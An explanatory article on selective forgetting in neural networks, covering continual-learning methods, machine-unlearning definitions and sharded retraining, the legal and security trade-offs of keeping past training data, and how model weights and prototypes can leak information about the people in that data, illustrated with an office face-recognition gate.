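# Selective forgetting in neural networks and the case for not storing past training data

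## Continual learning, rehearsal and deletion requests

Selective forgetting in a neural network means removing a chosen part of what the network has learned, such as one class of images or one person's records, while preserving the rest. Researchers in *continual learning* train one model on a sequence of datasets that arrive over time, and much of their work aims to stop the model from forgetting what it learned earlier. Researchers in *machine unlearning* change a trained model so that it no longer reflects specified training data. A system that keeps learning for years, and whose operator must sometimes remove data from it, needs methods from both fields. The operator may also prefer not to keep old training examples, so that they cannot be stolen. This does not necessarily make the system safer, because the network's weights, and any statistics the operator keeps with them, also carry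 information about the examples.

*Learning with Selective Forgetting* (Shibata, Irie and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a face-recognition system at an office entrance gate, which doesn't need to remember staff who have transferred to other departments. The system must also learn to recognise new staff. Suppose a company trains the gate's network in January on photographs of the accounts department and in June on photographs of the sales department. Each dataset is a *task*, and each person is a class. In September, Anna from accounts leaves. The network should stop recognising her and still recognise everyone else, but the company can't use January's photographs to retrain it because it deleted them in the spring.

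### Why new training overwrites old abilities

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures the network's errors on a set of examples. In June the loss covers only the sales photographs. It does not rise if the network gets worse at recognising accounts staff, so nothing holds the relevant weights in place. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) write that forgetting occurs because the weights that matter for task A change to meet the objectives of task B.

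Two weights and two invented losses are enough to show the mechanism. Let the loss on task A be

$$L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(100\,\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2\right),$$

which training has brought to its minimum at $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = 0$. Task A is very sensitive to the first weight and hardly sensitive to the second. Let the loss on task B be $L_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 2)^2$. Any two weights that add up to 2 solve task B perfectly, and the pair (0, 2) would do so while raising the loss on A only to 2. Gradient descent does not find that pair. The slope of $L_B$ is the same in both weights, so they move together from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the loss on B is zero and the loss on A has jumped to 50.5.

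Researchers call this sharp loss of earlier abilities *catastrophic forgetting*, and its severity came as a surprise. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the effects of the many small updates for a new task on earlier ones would mostly cancel out. But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found drastic forgetting in simple networks after even a little training on new data. The same network learns both tasks if the trainer mixes examples from them, so lack of room in the network doesn't explain the forgetting.

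### Rehearsal, penalties and separate parameters

*Rehearsal* mixes old data with new. The company keeps some photographs from January in a *replay buffer* and trains the network on them in June along with the new ones, so the total loss is the loss on the current data plus the loss on the replayed data. The buffer can be fairly small, because keeping an ability takes less training than acquiring it, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues object that it has to grow with the number of tasks. The gate's buffer also contains employees' faces, so Anna's pictures must be deleted from it when she leaves. The company can then retrain the network on the pictures that remain. Some methods replace the buffer with a generative model that produces artificial examples of the old classes. These methods are *exemplar-free*, meaning that they store no raw examples from earlier tasks, though a generator that can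 produce plausible images of the accounts staff has clearly retained some information about them.

A second defence keeps no pictures and instead penalises changes to the weights that mattered before. The best-known version is *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), from Kirkpatrick and colleagues. While training on task B it minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\, F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2,$$

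where $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on task A, $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts against the new one, and $F_i$ is a score for how much weight $i$ matters to task A. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with a stiffer spring on the more important weights. The score is the $i$-th entry on the diagonal of a matrix known as the Fisher information:

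$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A}\left[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*_A}(y|x)} \left[ \left( \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y|x)}{\partial \theta_i} \Big|_{\theta = \theta^*_A} \right)^2 \right] \right].$$

To calculate the value for weight $i$, we draw a label $y$ from the network's own predictions for an old example $x$, measure how strongly the log-probability of $y$ responds to a small change in that weight, and square the result. We then average over labels and examples. The full matrix also has entries for pairs of weights, which EWC ignores to save computation.

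Near a minimum the Fisher score matches the second derivative of the loss, so in the toy example the two scores are 100 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the penalised minimum lies at about (0.02, 1.96), where the loss on task B is 0.0002 and the loss on A is 1.94, compared with 50.5 after plain training. A penalty of equal strength on both weights does much worse. If it is strong enough to hold the loss on A to 1.94, the loss on B only falls from 2 to 1.29. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in real networks. They made several tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by choosing a different pixel shuffle for each task and applying it to every image. With plain training, the network forgot the first task. An equal penalty on all weights largely prevented this but left the network unable to learn the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned the second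 task and retained the first.

The way the score is computed affects accuracy more than most papers suggest. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five methods on small photographs from ten categories, learned as five tasks of two categories each. Accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 84.9% with the exact score, and 83.3% with a common shortcut that uses the true labels in place of the network's predictions. Computing the exact score from only 500 old examples per task gave 84.6%. Whichever version the company picks, it has to compute the scores while it still holds January's photographs. Afterwards it stores one number per weight, derived from those faces.

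One can also penalise changes in what the network outputs and leave the weights free to move. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, do this with no old data whatever. Before June's training starts, the company runs every sales photograph through January's network and records the probabilities that come out. A picture of Tom from sales might score 90% Anna, 9% Ben and 1% Carla. As identification this is absurd, but the record captures how the old network responds to a face. During training, the new network has to reproduce these responses on its outputs for accounts staff as well as learn the correct sales labels. The term that enforces this is a *distillation* loss, so called because it transfers the behaviour of one network to another:

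$$L_{old} = -\sum_{k} y'_k \log \hat{y}'_k, \qquad y'_k = \frac{y_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j y_j^{1/T}}, \qquad \hat{y}'_k = \frac{\hat{y}_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j \hat{y}_j^{1/T}}.$$

Here $y_k$ is the recorded probability for old class $k$, $\hat{y}_k$ is the current one, and the temperature $T$ gives more weight to small probabilities. At $T = 2$, the value Li and Hoiem chose, Tom's scores become roughly 70%, 22% and 7%. The full loss is $\lambda_o L_{old} + L_{new}$ plus a small standard term that keeps weights from growing, with $\lambda_o$ usually set to 1. The method's weakness is that it uses new images in place of old ones. Sales photographs look much like accounts photographs, but when two tasks have dissimilar images, the recorded responses may carry little information about the old task. Li and Hoiem therefore treat training on all the data together as an upper bound on their method's performance.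 In their standard form, both penalties preserve what the network has learned about Anna along with everyone else in accounts.

The remaining defence gives each task its own parameters or, in the extreme case, its own network. Training in June then cannot change the weights learned in January, so nothing is forgotten. But neither task benefits from the other, and someone must specify which network to use.

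### Task-incremental and class-incremental learning

That last condition separates *task-incremental* from *class-incremental* learning. In task-incremental learning, the system is given the task each input belongs to at test time, as if each employee pressed a button for accounts or sales before looking into the camera. In class-incremental learning, it receives only the image of the face and must choose among all the employees it has learned. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, define the first as a mapping from an input and a task to a label within that task, and the second as a mapping from an input alone to both task and label. They tested the same methods in both settings on Split MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five tasks of two, and Split CIFAR-100, which divides a hundred kinds of small colour photograph into ten tasks of ten.

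| Average accuracy after the last task (%) | Split MNIST, task known | Split MNIST, task unknown | Split CIFAR-100, task known | Split CIFAR-100, task unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.3 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 7.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.1 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 8.2 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 99.6 | 21.9 | 78.6 | 25.6 |
| Separate networks | 99.6 | – | 76.8 | – |
| Rehearsal, 100 examples per class | 99.0 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 37.6 |
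| All data together | 99.7 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 49.8 |

Exemplar-free methods match or beat rehearsal when the network is told which task each input belongs to. Without that information, EWC is no better than doing nothing to prevent forgetting. It scores about 20% on Split MNIST, which is what a network would score if it classified only the last two digits it learned correctly.

*Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) traces the gap to two causes that arise only when the task is unknown. The first is confusion between tasks. The network learned to tell Anna from Ben in January and Tom from Uma in June, but it was never trained to tell Anna from Tom, so it may lack the features that separate them, even if it remembers January's training perfectly. The second is a bias towards recent classes, since the network has just seen many examples of sales staff and few or none of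 accounts. Rehearsal helps with both because it puts old and new faces into the same batch, but it is not the only remedy. In the same experiments, a method that trains a small generative model for each class, and at test time picks the class whose model fits the input best, reached 93.8% and 46.8% with the task unknown and no stored examples, ahead of rehearsal on both datasets. A hundred examples per class is also a generous buffer for CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class.

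### What counts as unlearning

Now Anna asks the company to remove her data. Her photographs are the *forget set*, and all the other training data are the *retain set*. The standard of comparison is the *retrained model*, which the company would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone. The initial weights and the order of the examples are random, so two training runs on identical data give slightly different networks. The definitions therefore compare distributions of models.

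Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set them out as follows. Unlearning is *exact* if the models it produces have the same distribution as retrained models. It is *approximate* if the distance between the two distributions stays below some tolerance, under a stated measure of distance. A widely used measure comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation's output can reveal about any one record. Write $U$ for the unlearned model and $W$ for the retrained one. For every set $R$ of possible models,

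$$\Pr[U \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[W \in R] + \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr[W \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U \in R] + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, a test that flags half of all retrained models flags at most about 55% of unlearned ones, so an outsider learns very little from the result. *Certified* unlearning is approximate unlearning with a proof that such a bound holds. *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) contrasts it with empirical methods, which are faster and apply more widely but have no guarantee. Retraining from scratch satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$, but it usually takes too much computation to be practical.

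Retraining also needs the retain set, and the company has thrown most of that away. If Anna supplies her photographs again, the company could try to remove their influence using only those photographs and the trained model. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves that this is not always possible, because different datasets can lead to the same model. For example, suppose a learner keeps only the largest number it has seen. The datasets {2, 9} and {8, 9} both give the model 9. Once the 9 is deleted, the correct model is 2 for the first dataset and 8 for the second, but the trained model and the forget set are identical in both cases. The missing information has to be kept either in stored data or in the model itself, so discarding old examples does not necessarily make later deletion simpler.

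### Forgetting a record, a class or a task

"Forget Anna" can mean several things. Suppose first that she still works there and wants a single photograph withdrawn. The retrained model was trained on her other photographs and will almost certainly still open the gate, even when shown the withdrawn picture. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, stress that a correct deletion removes only the extra knowledge that came from training on the record. They measure this extra knowledge with a memorisation score, which is the probability that the model labels the record correctly when trained with it, minus the probability when trained without it. The score may be close to zero for an ordinary portrait but could be large for the one picture of Anna in a carnival mask. Requests under privacy law, such as the European "right to be forgotten",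 typically concern the deletion of records in this sense.

When Anna leaves the company, the deletion request covers her whole class. Triantafillou and colleagues use "unlearning" for removing an entire concept or behaviour, possibly from just a few examples of it, and "untraining" for removing specific records. The two are the same if the forget set contains every training photograph of Anna. Shibata and colleagues divide the learned classes into a *preservation set* and a *deletion set*, and require only that the network label the first correctly and the second incorrectly. A gate that outputs "Ben" whenever Anna appears would pass this test, even though her features may remain in the weights and a network never trained on her photographs might behave quite differently. Yoon and colleagues similarly object that language model researchers often treat a failure to give the old answer as proof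 of forgetting. Distinguishing forgetting from a changed output requires other tests, such as *membership inference*, which tries to establish whether a given record was in the training data.

If the company closes the accounts department, it will want the network to forget everything it learned in January, when it trained on accounts. The result should match a network trained only on sales. Switching off the outputs for accounts staff does not achieve this, because June's training started from January's weights and built on the features already there. If each task had a fully separate network, the company could just delete the file for the accounts network.

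Work on selective forgetting predates these distinctions. *Use it or Lose it* (2015) describes a network that kept retraining on image classes recalled at random. It retained the frequently recalled classes perfectly and forgot the others to a degree that depended on how rarely they were recalled. Cao and Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in the same year. In 2019, Ginart and colleagues developed deletion methods for k-means clustering, and Bourtoule and colleagues divided the training data among several small models so that a deletion would not require retraining everything. In 2020, Golatkar and colleagues removed information from a network's weights using the Fisher matrix, which EWC uses to protect them. None of this work addressed networks that keep learning new tasks. Shibata and colleagues, who believed they were the first to study selective forgetting in that setting,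 added the strict condition that once a new task begins, neither the original examples from earlier tasks nor generative models of them remain available. Their method ties each class to a random image, called a "mnemonic code", which the operator can later discard.

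## Deciding whether to keep past training data

Whether the company was right to delete January's photographs depends on the risks of keeping them and on what it can no longer do now that they are gone.

### The security argument

Researchers who work on exemplar-free training often mention privacy as a motive, usually in a sentence or two. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A replay buffer holds raw records in readable form.
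2. Thieves can steal such records, insiders can misuse them and courts can demand them. Anyone with write access can alter them, and the operator can keep them for longer than the people concerned agreed to.
3. A system without a buffer holds no such records, so these routes close.
4. Therefore a system without a buffer is safer.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The company can encrypt the buffer between training sessions, but rehearsal requires the unencrypted pictures, so someone must hold the key. Tampering is the least familiar of the routes. If an intruder files five photographs of himself under Ben's name, the network learns at the next training session to identify him as Ben and open the gate. If the buffer holds twenty pictures per person, a quarter of the pictures labelled "Ben" now show the intruder.

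The weak step is from 3 to 4. Closing the routes through the buffer makes the whole system safer only if the company has no other copy of the pictures, the weights and stored statistics do not reveal the same information, and discarding the pictures creates no larger risk elsewhere. The first condition fails whenever the personnel department keeps badge photographs. The second may not hold either, because trained networks can leak information about their training data.

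Published versions of the argument vary in strength. Masana and colleagues make the modest claim that incremental learning can help systems that learn from data they should not store permanently, such as patient records where the law prevents long-term storage. They call not storing exemplars "an important characteristic" of methods that should preserve privacy, which allows for other requirements. In *PASS++*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write that privacy and safety concerns may rule out storing data in some situations. Their method keeps one *prototype* per class, the average feature vector of its examples. They describe this as more "privacy-friendly" than replay, which is a fairly safe claim when the comparison is with storing photographs.

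*ACIL* (Zhuang, Weng and colleagues, 2022) makes the boldest version of the claim, stating that its method ensures data privacy because later training uses no historical data. The paper adds that "privacy" in class-incremental learning means not re-using past exemplars, which may differ from its meaning in other fields. By that definition, every method without a buffer protects privacy, regardless of what a thief could infer from the remaining files. ACIL still keeps a matrix computed from the features of every past example. The definition therefore supports premise 3 but does not establish the conclusion.

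### Exposure and court orders

Stored training data do get out, though the documented cases are not closely comparable to a private replay buffer. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, June 2026) reports a search of every public dataset on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The search found 221,303 working credentials, such as passwords and access keys, in 6,003 datasets. One credential gave access to 393 GB of personal data covering, by Ayrey's estimate, about 3.7% of the world's population. Ayrey's employer sells software for this kind of search. The datasets were already public, so nobody had to break in. The finding is still relevant to private stores because people who collect training data in bulk often don't know what they have collected, so they can't judge how much harm a theft would do.

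Insiders can also see stored data without a break-in. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that those prompts can include sensitive personal information. Cox, a reporter, had seen real prompts and leaked internal documents, so some of this material had reached someone outside the staff who work with it. Carelessness can also expose stored data. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes an open storage folder at the AI service 302.ai that exposed 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. These were logs rather than training data, and nobody has confirmed malicious access.

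The evidence is strongest for courts. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused their request that OpenAI preserve all of them. But on 13 May she ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The district judge left the order in place in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

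OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025 under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. If a user elsewhere deleted a chat that summer, expecting it to disappear within 30 days, OpenAI may have kept a copy for much longer. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

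The preservation order did not affect businesses that had a zero-data-retention agreement with OpenAI. *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company never stores these customers' prompts or answers, so there was nothing to preserve. This is a real example of premise 3. The order concerned chat logs, not training sets, but a court that thought a replay buffer relevant to a case could presumably order a company to keep it too.

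The same litigation shows that deletion also carries legal risks. OpenAI had deleted two training datasets, Books1 and Books2, because, it said, it no longer used them. Wang, quoted by the news site ArcaMax, called them "the only training datasets that, according to OpenAI, have ever been deleted". In November 2025 she ordered the company to disclose its in-house lawyers' messages about deleting data from LibGen, a pirate library. She considered the messages likely to bear on whether any infringement was wilful, which would raise the possible damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). In July 2026 the news organisations asked for sanctions, according to O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). They accuse OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence, including by deleting conversation logs, according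 to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Still, a company that discards each task's data on a fixed schedule, under a policy written before any dispute, is much easier to defend than one that deletes a single awkward dataset.

### What data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets an organisation keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purposes for processing them require. This does not forbid replay buffers, because preventing the gate from forgetting current employees is a purpose that lasts as long as they work there. For Anna, that purpose ends when she leaves. The GDPR also gives people a right to erasure in certain cases, for example when the data are no longer necessary, or when someone withdraws the consent the processing relied on and no other legal ground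 applies. Consent is especially important for face recognition, because the law treats face data used for identification as biometric and normally requires explicit consent or another specific exception.

How much the company may keep depends partly on the alternatives. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out its position on AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). An organisation that relies on its "legitimate interest" to process personal data must show that the processing is necessary, and regulators should ask whether a less intrusive method would serve the same end. The accuracy of exemplar-free training therefore matters legally as well as technically. If employees tell the gate their department, exemplar-free methods match rehearsal, so a buffer of stored pictures is difficult to justify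 on these grounds. The case for keeping some pictures is stronger if the gate has only the face to identify someone by.

Deleting the buffer does not exempt the network from data protection law. The EDPB considers that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that regulators must judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model must carry an insignificant likelihood both of someone extracting training subjects' personal data from it and of someone obtaining such data through queries, taking into account all the means that could reasonably be expected to be used. A model designed to supply personal data about the people in its training set can't be anonymous. The gate probably belongs in that category, since it is designed to name the people whose photographs trained it.

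If a regulator finds that a company trained on personal data unlawfully, it can impose a fine or order the company to erase part of the dataset, the whole dataset or the model. In deciding which remedy is proportionate, the regulator may consider how the company could correct the violation, for example by retraining, which the EDPB mentions. A company can offer to retrain without the unlawful data only if it has kept the lawful data, so one that has discarded everything has a weaker case against an order to erase the model. The EDPB also suggests a safeguard that requires keeping data for longer, which is to leave a reasonable interval between collecting a dataset and training on it so that people can exercise their rights before their data enter the model.

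Discarding also makes audits harder. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies. If Ben claims in October that he never agreed to take part, the company can't check whether he was in January's photographs. An auditor who wants to measure how well membership inference works against the gate needs some records that were definitely in the training set, but the company has discarded them. A list of names and file fingerprints would let the company check whether Ben was included, but the list is itself a record about identifiable people, and the auditor would still need the photographs.

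### Sharded retraining

The most direct way to honour a deletion request is to retrain without the record. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) reduces the computation this takes with a scheme called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The operator divides the training data into *shards*, trains a separate network on each, and combines their predictions by vote at test time. When a deletion request arrives, the operator retrains only the network whose shard contained the record, because the others were not trained on it. The unlearning is exact because that network is retrained without the record.

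The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If $K$ requests fall at random on $S$ equal shards, any one shard escapes them all with probability $(1-1/S)^K$, so the expected number of shards to retrain is

$$S\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right).$$

With 20 shards, eight deletion requests affect 6.7 shards on average, so retraining those shards takes about a third of the work of retraining all of them. Sixty requests affect 19.1 shards on average, so sharding saves almost no work. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stops helping once requests reach about three times the number of shards.

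Slicing saves a little more. The operator divides each shard into $R$ slices, trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, and saves the network's state before adding each new slice. To delete a record in slice $i$, the operator reloads the state from before slice $i$ and repeats the training from there. Step $k$ handles $k$ slices, so if every step makes the same number of passes over its data, its cost is proportional to $k$. Averaged over all positions of the record, the share of a shard's training that the operator must repeat is

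$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{R} k^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{R} k} = \frac{2R+1}{3R},$$

which is 67% for 50 slices and never falls below two thirds. Together the two formulas predict a speed-up of about 4.4 for eight requests with 20 shards and 50 slices. Bourtoule and colleagues measured 4.63 on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 for eighteen requests on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on these simple tasks.

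Accuracy falls more on harder tasks, because each network sees only a twentieth of the data. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the speed-up for 39 requests was 1.36 times. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses, fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from networks already trained on other data reduced that drop to about two points.

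SISA is better suited to removing single photographs than to removing all of Anna's. If the company has a hundred photographs of her and spreads them at random over 20 shards, they will land in 19.9 shards on average, and removing her means retraining practically everything. Putting them all in one shard would confine the retraining, but then only one network could recognise her, and the other nineteen would outvote it. *Class removal* therefore needs a different way to divide the data or combine the answers. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) addresses this problem, starting with an ordinary network that needed complete retraining to remove one class and then moving to increasingly elaborate variants of SISA.

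All of this assumes that the operator still has the data. SISA reduces the computation needed for deletion when a company keeps everything, but it doesn't help one that has kept only the finished networks. Saved states have one use without any data. If the company kept a copy of the network from the end of January, before the June training, it could later remove all of the sales department's influence exactly by going back to that copy. It could not use the copy to remove accounts and keep sales.

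### What each unlearning method needs

Other methods change the trained network directly, which is faster than retraining, but most of them also need old examples. Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith (2025), in *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*, point out that this conflicts with continual learning, which usually discards past data. They classify the main methods by what each requires. The table adds retraining and SISA, which need no examples from the forget set, though the operator must know which records to leave out.

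| Method | How it works | Needs the forget set | Needs the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trains a new network on the remaining data | No | Yes |
| SISA | Retrains the networks whose shards held the records | No | Yes, for those shards |
| BadTeacher | Makes the network imitate a random one on the forget set and trains it normally on the rest | Yes | Yes |
| SCRUB | Moves the network away from its old answers on the forget set and holds it to them elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
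| SalUn | Changes only the weights that matter most to the forget set | Yes | Yes |
| SSD | Shrinks weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the training data overall | Yes | Yes |
| JiT | Makes the outputs less sensitive to small changes in the forgotten inputs | Yes | No |
| GKT | Generates artificial examples to use in place of real ones | No | No |
| UnCLe | Replaces the parameters it generates for a task with noise | No | No |

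The entry for SSD is stricter than it needs to be. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023), which introduced the method, describes it as not requiring long-term storage of the training data. SSD compares how much each weight matters to the forget set with how much it matters to the full training data, using the same Fisher information as EWC. The company could calculate the scores for the full training data in January, while it still has the photographs, and keep only one number per weight. The only photographs it would need in September are Anna's. So the useful distinction is between methods that need old examples at the time of deletion and methods that can use a summary prepared in advance.

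JiT needs only the trained model and the forget set, the least of any method that uses real examples, so it would suit a company if Anna supplied her photographs again. Like any method limited to those two inputs, though, it can't guarantee exact unlearning in every case. GKT and UnCLe need no old data. However, UnCLe works only on a network built for it from the start, so a company that wants this option has to choose it before January's training.

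A replay buffer does not fully solve the problem either. Adhikari and colleagues gave six existing unlearning methods, including BadTeacher, SCRUB and GKT, a buffer of past examples and tested them on a long series of learning and unlearning steps. Removing one task damaged the network's performance on another that it was supposed to keep. When that second task was later removed, the network partly regained its accuracy on it during further training, even though the buffer no longer held any of the task's examples. This happened with every method except SCRUB, which had collapsed altogether.

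### The size of a replay buffer

In *Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning via Incremental Representation*, Huang, An and colleagues (2024) describe memory demand as a main limitation of buffers. They quote figures for two common test settings, each with 100 classes and 20 stored images per class.

| | Buffer | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 5.85 MB | 1.76 MB |
| ImageNet100, ResNet-18 | 287 MB | 42.6 MB |

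The buffers are 3.3 and 6.7 times as large as the networks. These figures assume uncompressed images. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three one-byte colour values each, so it takes 3,072 bytes, and 2,000 images take 5.85 MB. Prototypes take far less space. A standard ResNet-32 represents each image with 64 numbers, so 100 prototypes at four bytes per number take about 25 kB.

Memory is a serious constraint on a small robot, but not at an office gate, where any ordinary computer could store either buffer. EWC also needs memory, because it stores the old value and importance score of every weight alongside the current network. For the smaller network, these take up 3.5 MB, more than half the size of the buffer they replace. A smaller buffer isn't necessarily safer either, since the smaller one here would fit in an email attachment, which makes it easier to steal.

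The buffer's limited size matters more for deletion. Twenty images per class are 4% of CIFAR-100's training set. That is enough for useful rehearsal, but a network trained from scratch on those images alone would be much weaker than one retrained on all the remaining data. An operator with a small buffer therefore runs all the risks of holding readable records and still can't retrain exactly. A company that expects many deletion requests may do better to keep the full dataset in an offline archive that staff open only for deletions and audits. This exposes the pictures less often than a buffer that every training session must read. But the archive doesn't protect against court orders, and the company must still delete people's pictures from it when they leave.

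### Questions to answer before choosing

A team should settle these points before the first training session, since some options disappear once training starts or the data are gone.

1. Does another copy of the records exist, in backups or in another department? If so, deleting the training copy closes few of the routes, and the team should first find out who can reach the others.
2. Will the system be told which task each input belongs to? This largely determines how much accuracy the team gives up by training without stored examples.
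3. What will people ask the operator to delete, and how often? A handful of single records each year suits SISA, while the removal of whole departments favours a network with separable parts.
4. Must a deletion be exact, or would an approximate one do? Without old data, exactness usually depends on having prepared for it, through separate networks or saved states.
5. Which statistics should the operator compute while it still has the examples? SSD's importance scores are cheap to calculate in January and impossible to calculate properly in June.
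6. Could anyone later demand proof of what the training data contained? Regulators and people like Ben might, and so might the other side in a lawsuit.
7. Is a legal dispute under way or likely? A routine deletion may then count as destroying evidence, and the team needs a lawyer's answer before it deletes anything.
8. Who will be able to copy the weights and the stored statistics? If outsiders can, the absence of a buffer gives the people in the training data much less protection.

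## What can leak when no examples are stored

After the company deletes January's photographs, the gate's computer still holds the network. Depending on the training method, it may also hold an older copy of the network, an average feature vector for each employee, a matrix of feature statistics or a set of artificial images. All of these come from the photographs, and some reveal far more than others.

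### The weights

*Model inversion* means working backwards from a trained model to its training data. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) separates attacks that try to recover actual training examples from attacks that produce a *class representative*, an image typical of everything the model puts in one class. To get a representative of Anna's class, an attacker searches for an image that the network labels "Anna" with high confidence. Many images meet this condition, including some that look like noise. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) explains that the search therefore needs an image prior, a term that favours plausible natural pictures. For a class such as "dog", the result is a generic dog, which does not reveal anyone's photograph. At the gate, each class is one person, so a good class representative shows that person's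 face.

Recovering a particular photograph is harder. A well-known attack by Haim and colleagues applies to certain networks that sort inputs into two classes. Long training pushes their weights towards a point that satisfies

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \, \nabla_\theta \left[\, y_i\, \Phi(\theta; x_i) \right],$$

where $\Phi(\theta; x_i)$ is the network's output for example $x_i$, $y_i$ is the example's label (1 or −1), and $\lambda_i \ge 0$ measures how much the example shaped the weights. The attacker has the weights and adjusts invented examples until the equation holds. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, prove that this can't work reliably without prior knowledge of the data, because many other sets of examples satisfy the equation too, and some may lie arbitrarily far from the real ones.

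Different training sets can produce the same weights, so an attacker who sees only the weights can't always tell which examples produced them. Suppose a learner with two weights picks the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1, where the score is $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$. Trained on the examples (1, 3) and (3, 1), it gets the weights (¼, ¼). It gets the same weights from (0, 4) and (4, 0), from the single example (2, 2), and from (−100, 104) and (104, −100). An attacker who knows that all values lie between 0 and 4 can rule out the last pair but not the others.

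In experiments on synthetic data and small photographs, Refael and colleagues found that the attack worked less well when the attacker had a vaguer idea of the possible pixel values. More thorough training also made the attack harder. In the gray-box experiments, however, class representatives increasingly resembled the training examples as training went on, so we can't say in general whether longer training makes a network safer. The proof also gives the company limited reassurance, because anyone who steals the gate's network knows that the pictures are of faces.

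A company would probably build its gate on a network that someone else had already trained on other images. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) attacks models of this kind. The attack first recovers feature vectors, then turns them into images, which takes about 30 minutes per vector on one graphics processor. There are thousands of candidate vectors, too many to convert them all, and the attacker has no originals to compare them with. Grouping similar candidates and averaging each group still picked out good reconstructions.

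### Prototypes

In symbols, the prototype of a class $c$ with $n_c$ examples is

$$p_c = \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{x \in c} f(x).$$

Suppose Carla joined on the last day of January and the company took only one photograph of her, so $n_c = 1$. If the network represents a face with three numbers and hers are (0.2, 1.4, 0.7), then her prototype is the same vector. The company has deleted her photograph but kept its exact feature vector.

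Anna's prototype averages a hundred photographs, so it doesn't match any one of them. But averaging mostly removes what differs between the pictures, such as lighting and pose, and leaves a description of Anna's face. Anyone who also has the network can run a folder of photographs through it and look for the vectors closest to her prototype. This would find Anna in pictures taken elsewhere, without any inversion.

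Attackers can also train a second network to turn face vectors back into images. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) cites success rates above 90% in earlier work. Some defences train the face network to put less sensitive information into its vectors, but they help only partly. Among defended models that were at least 80% accurate, attackers could still re-identify 30% or more of the users.

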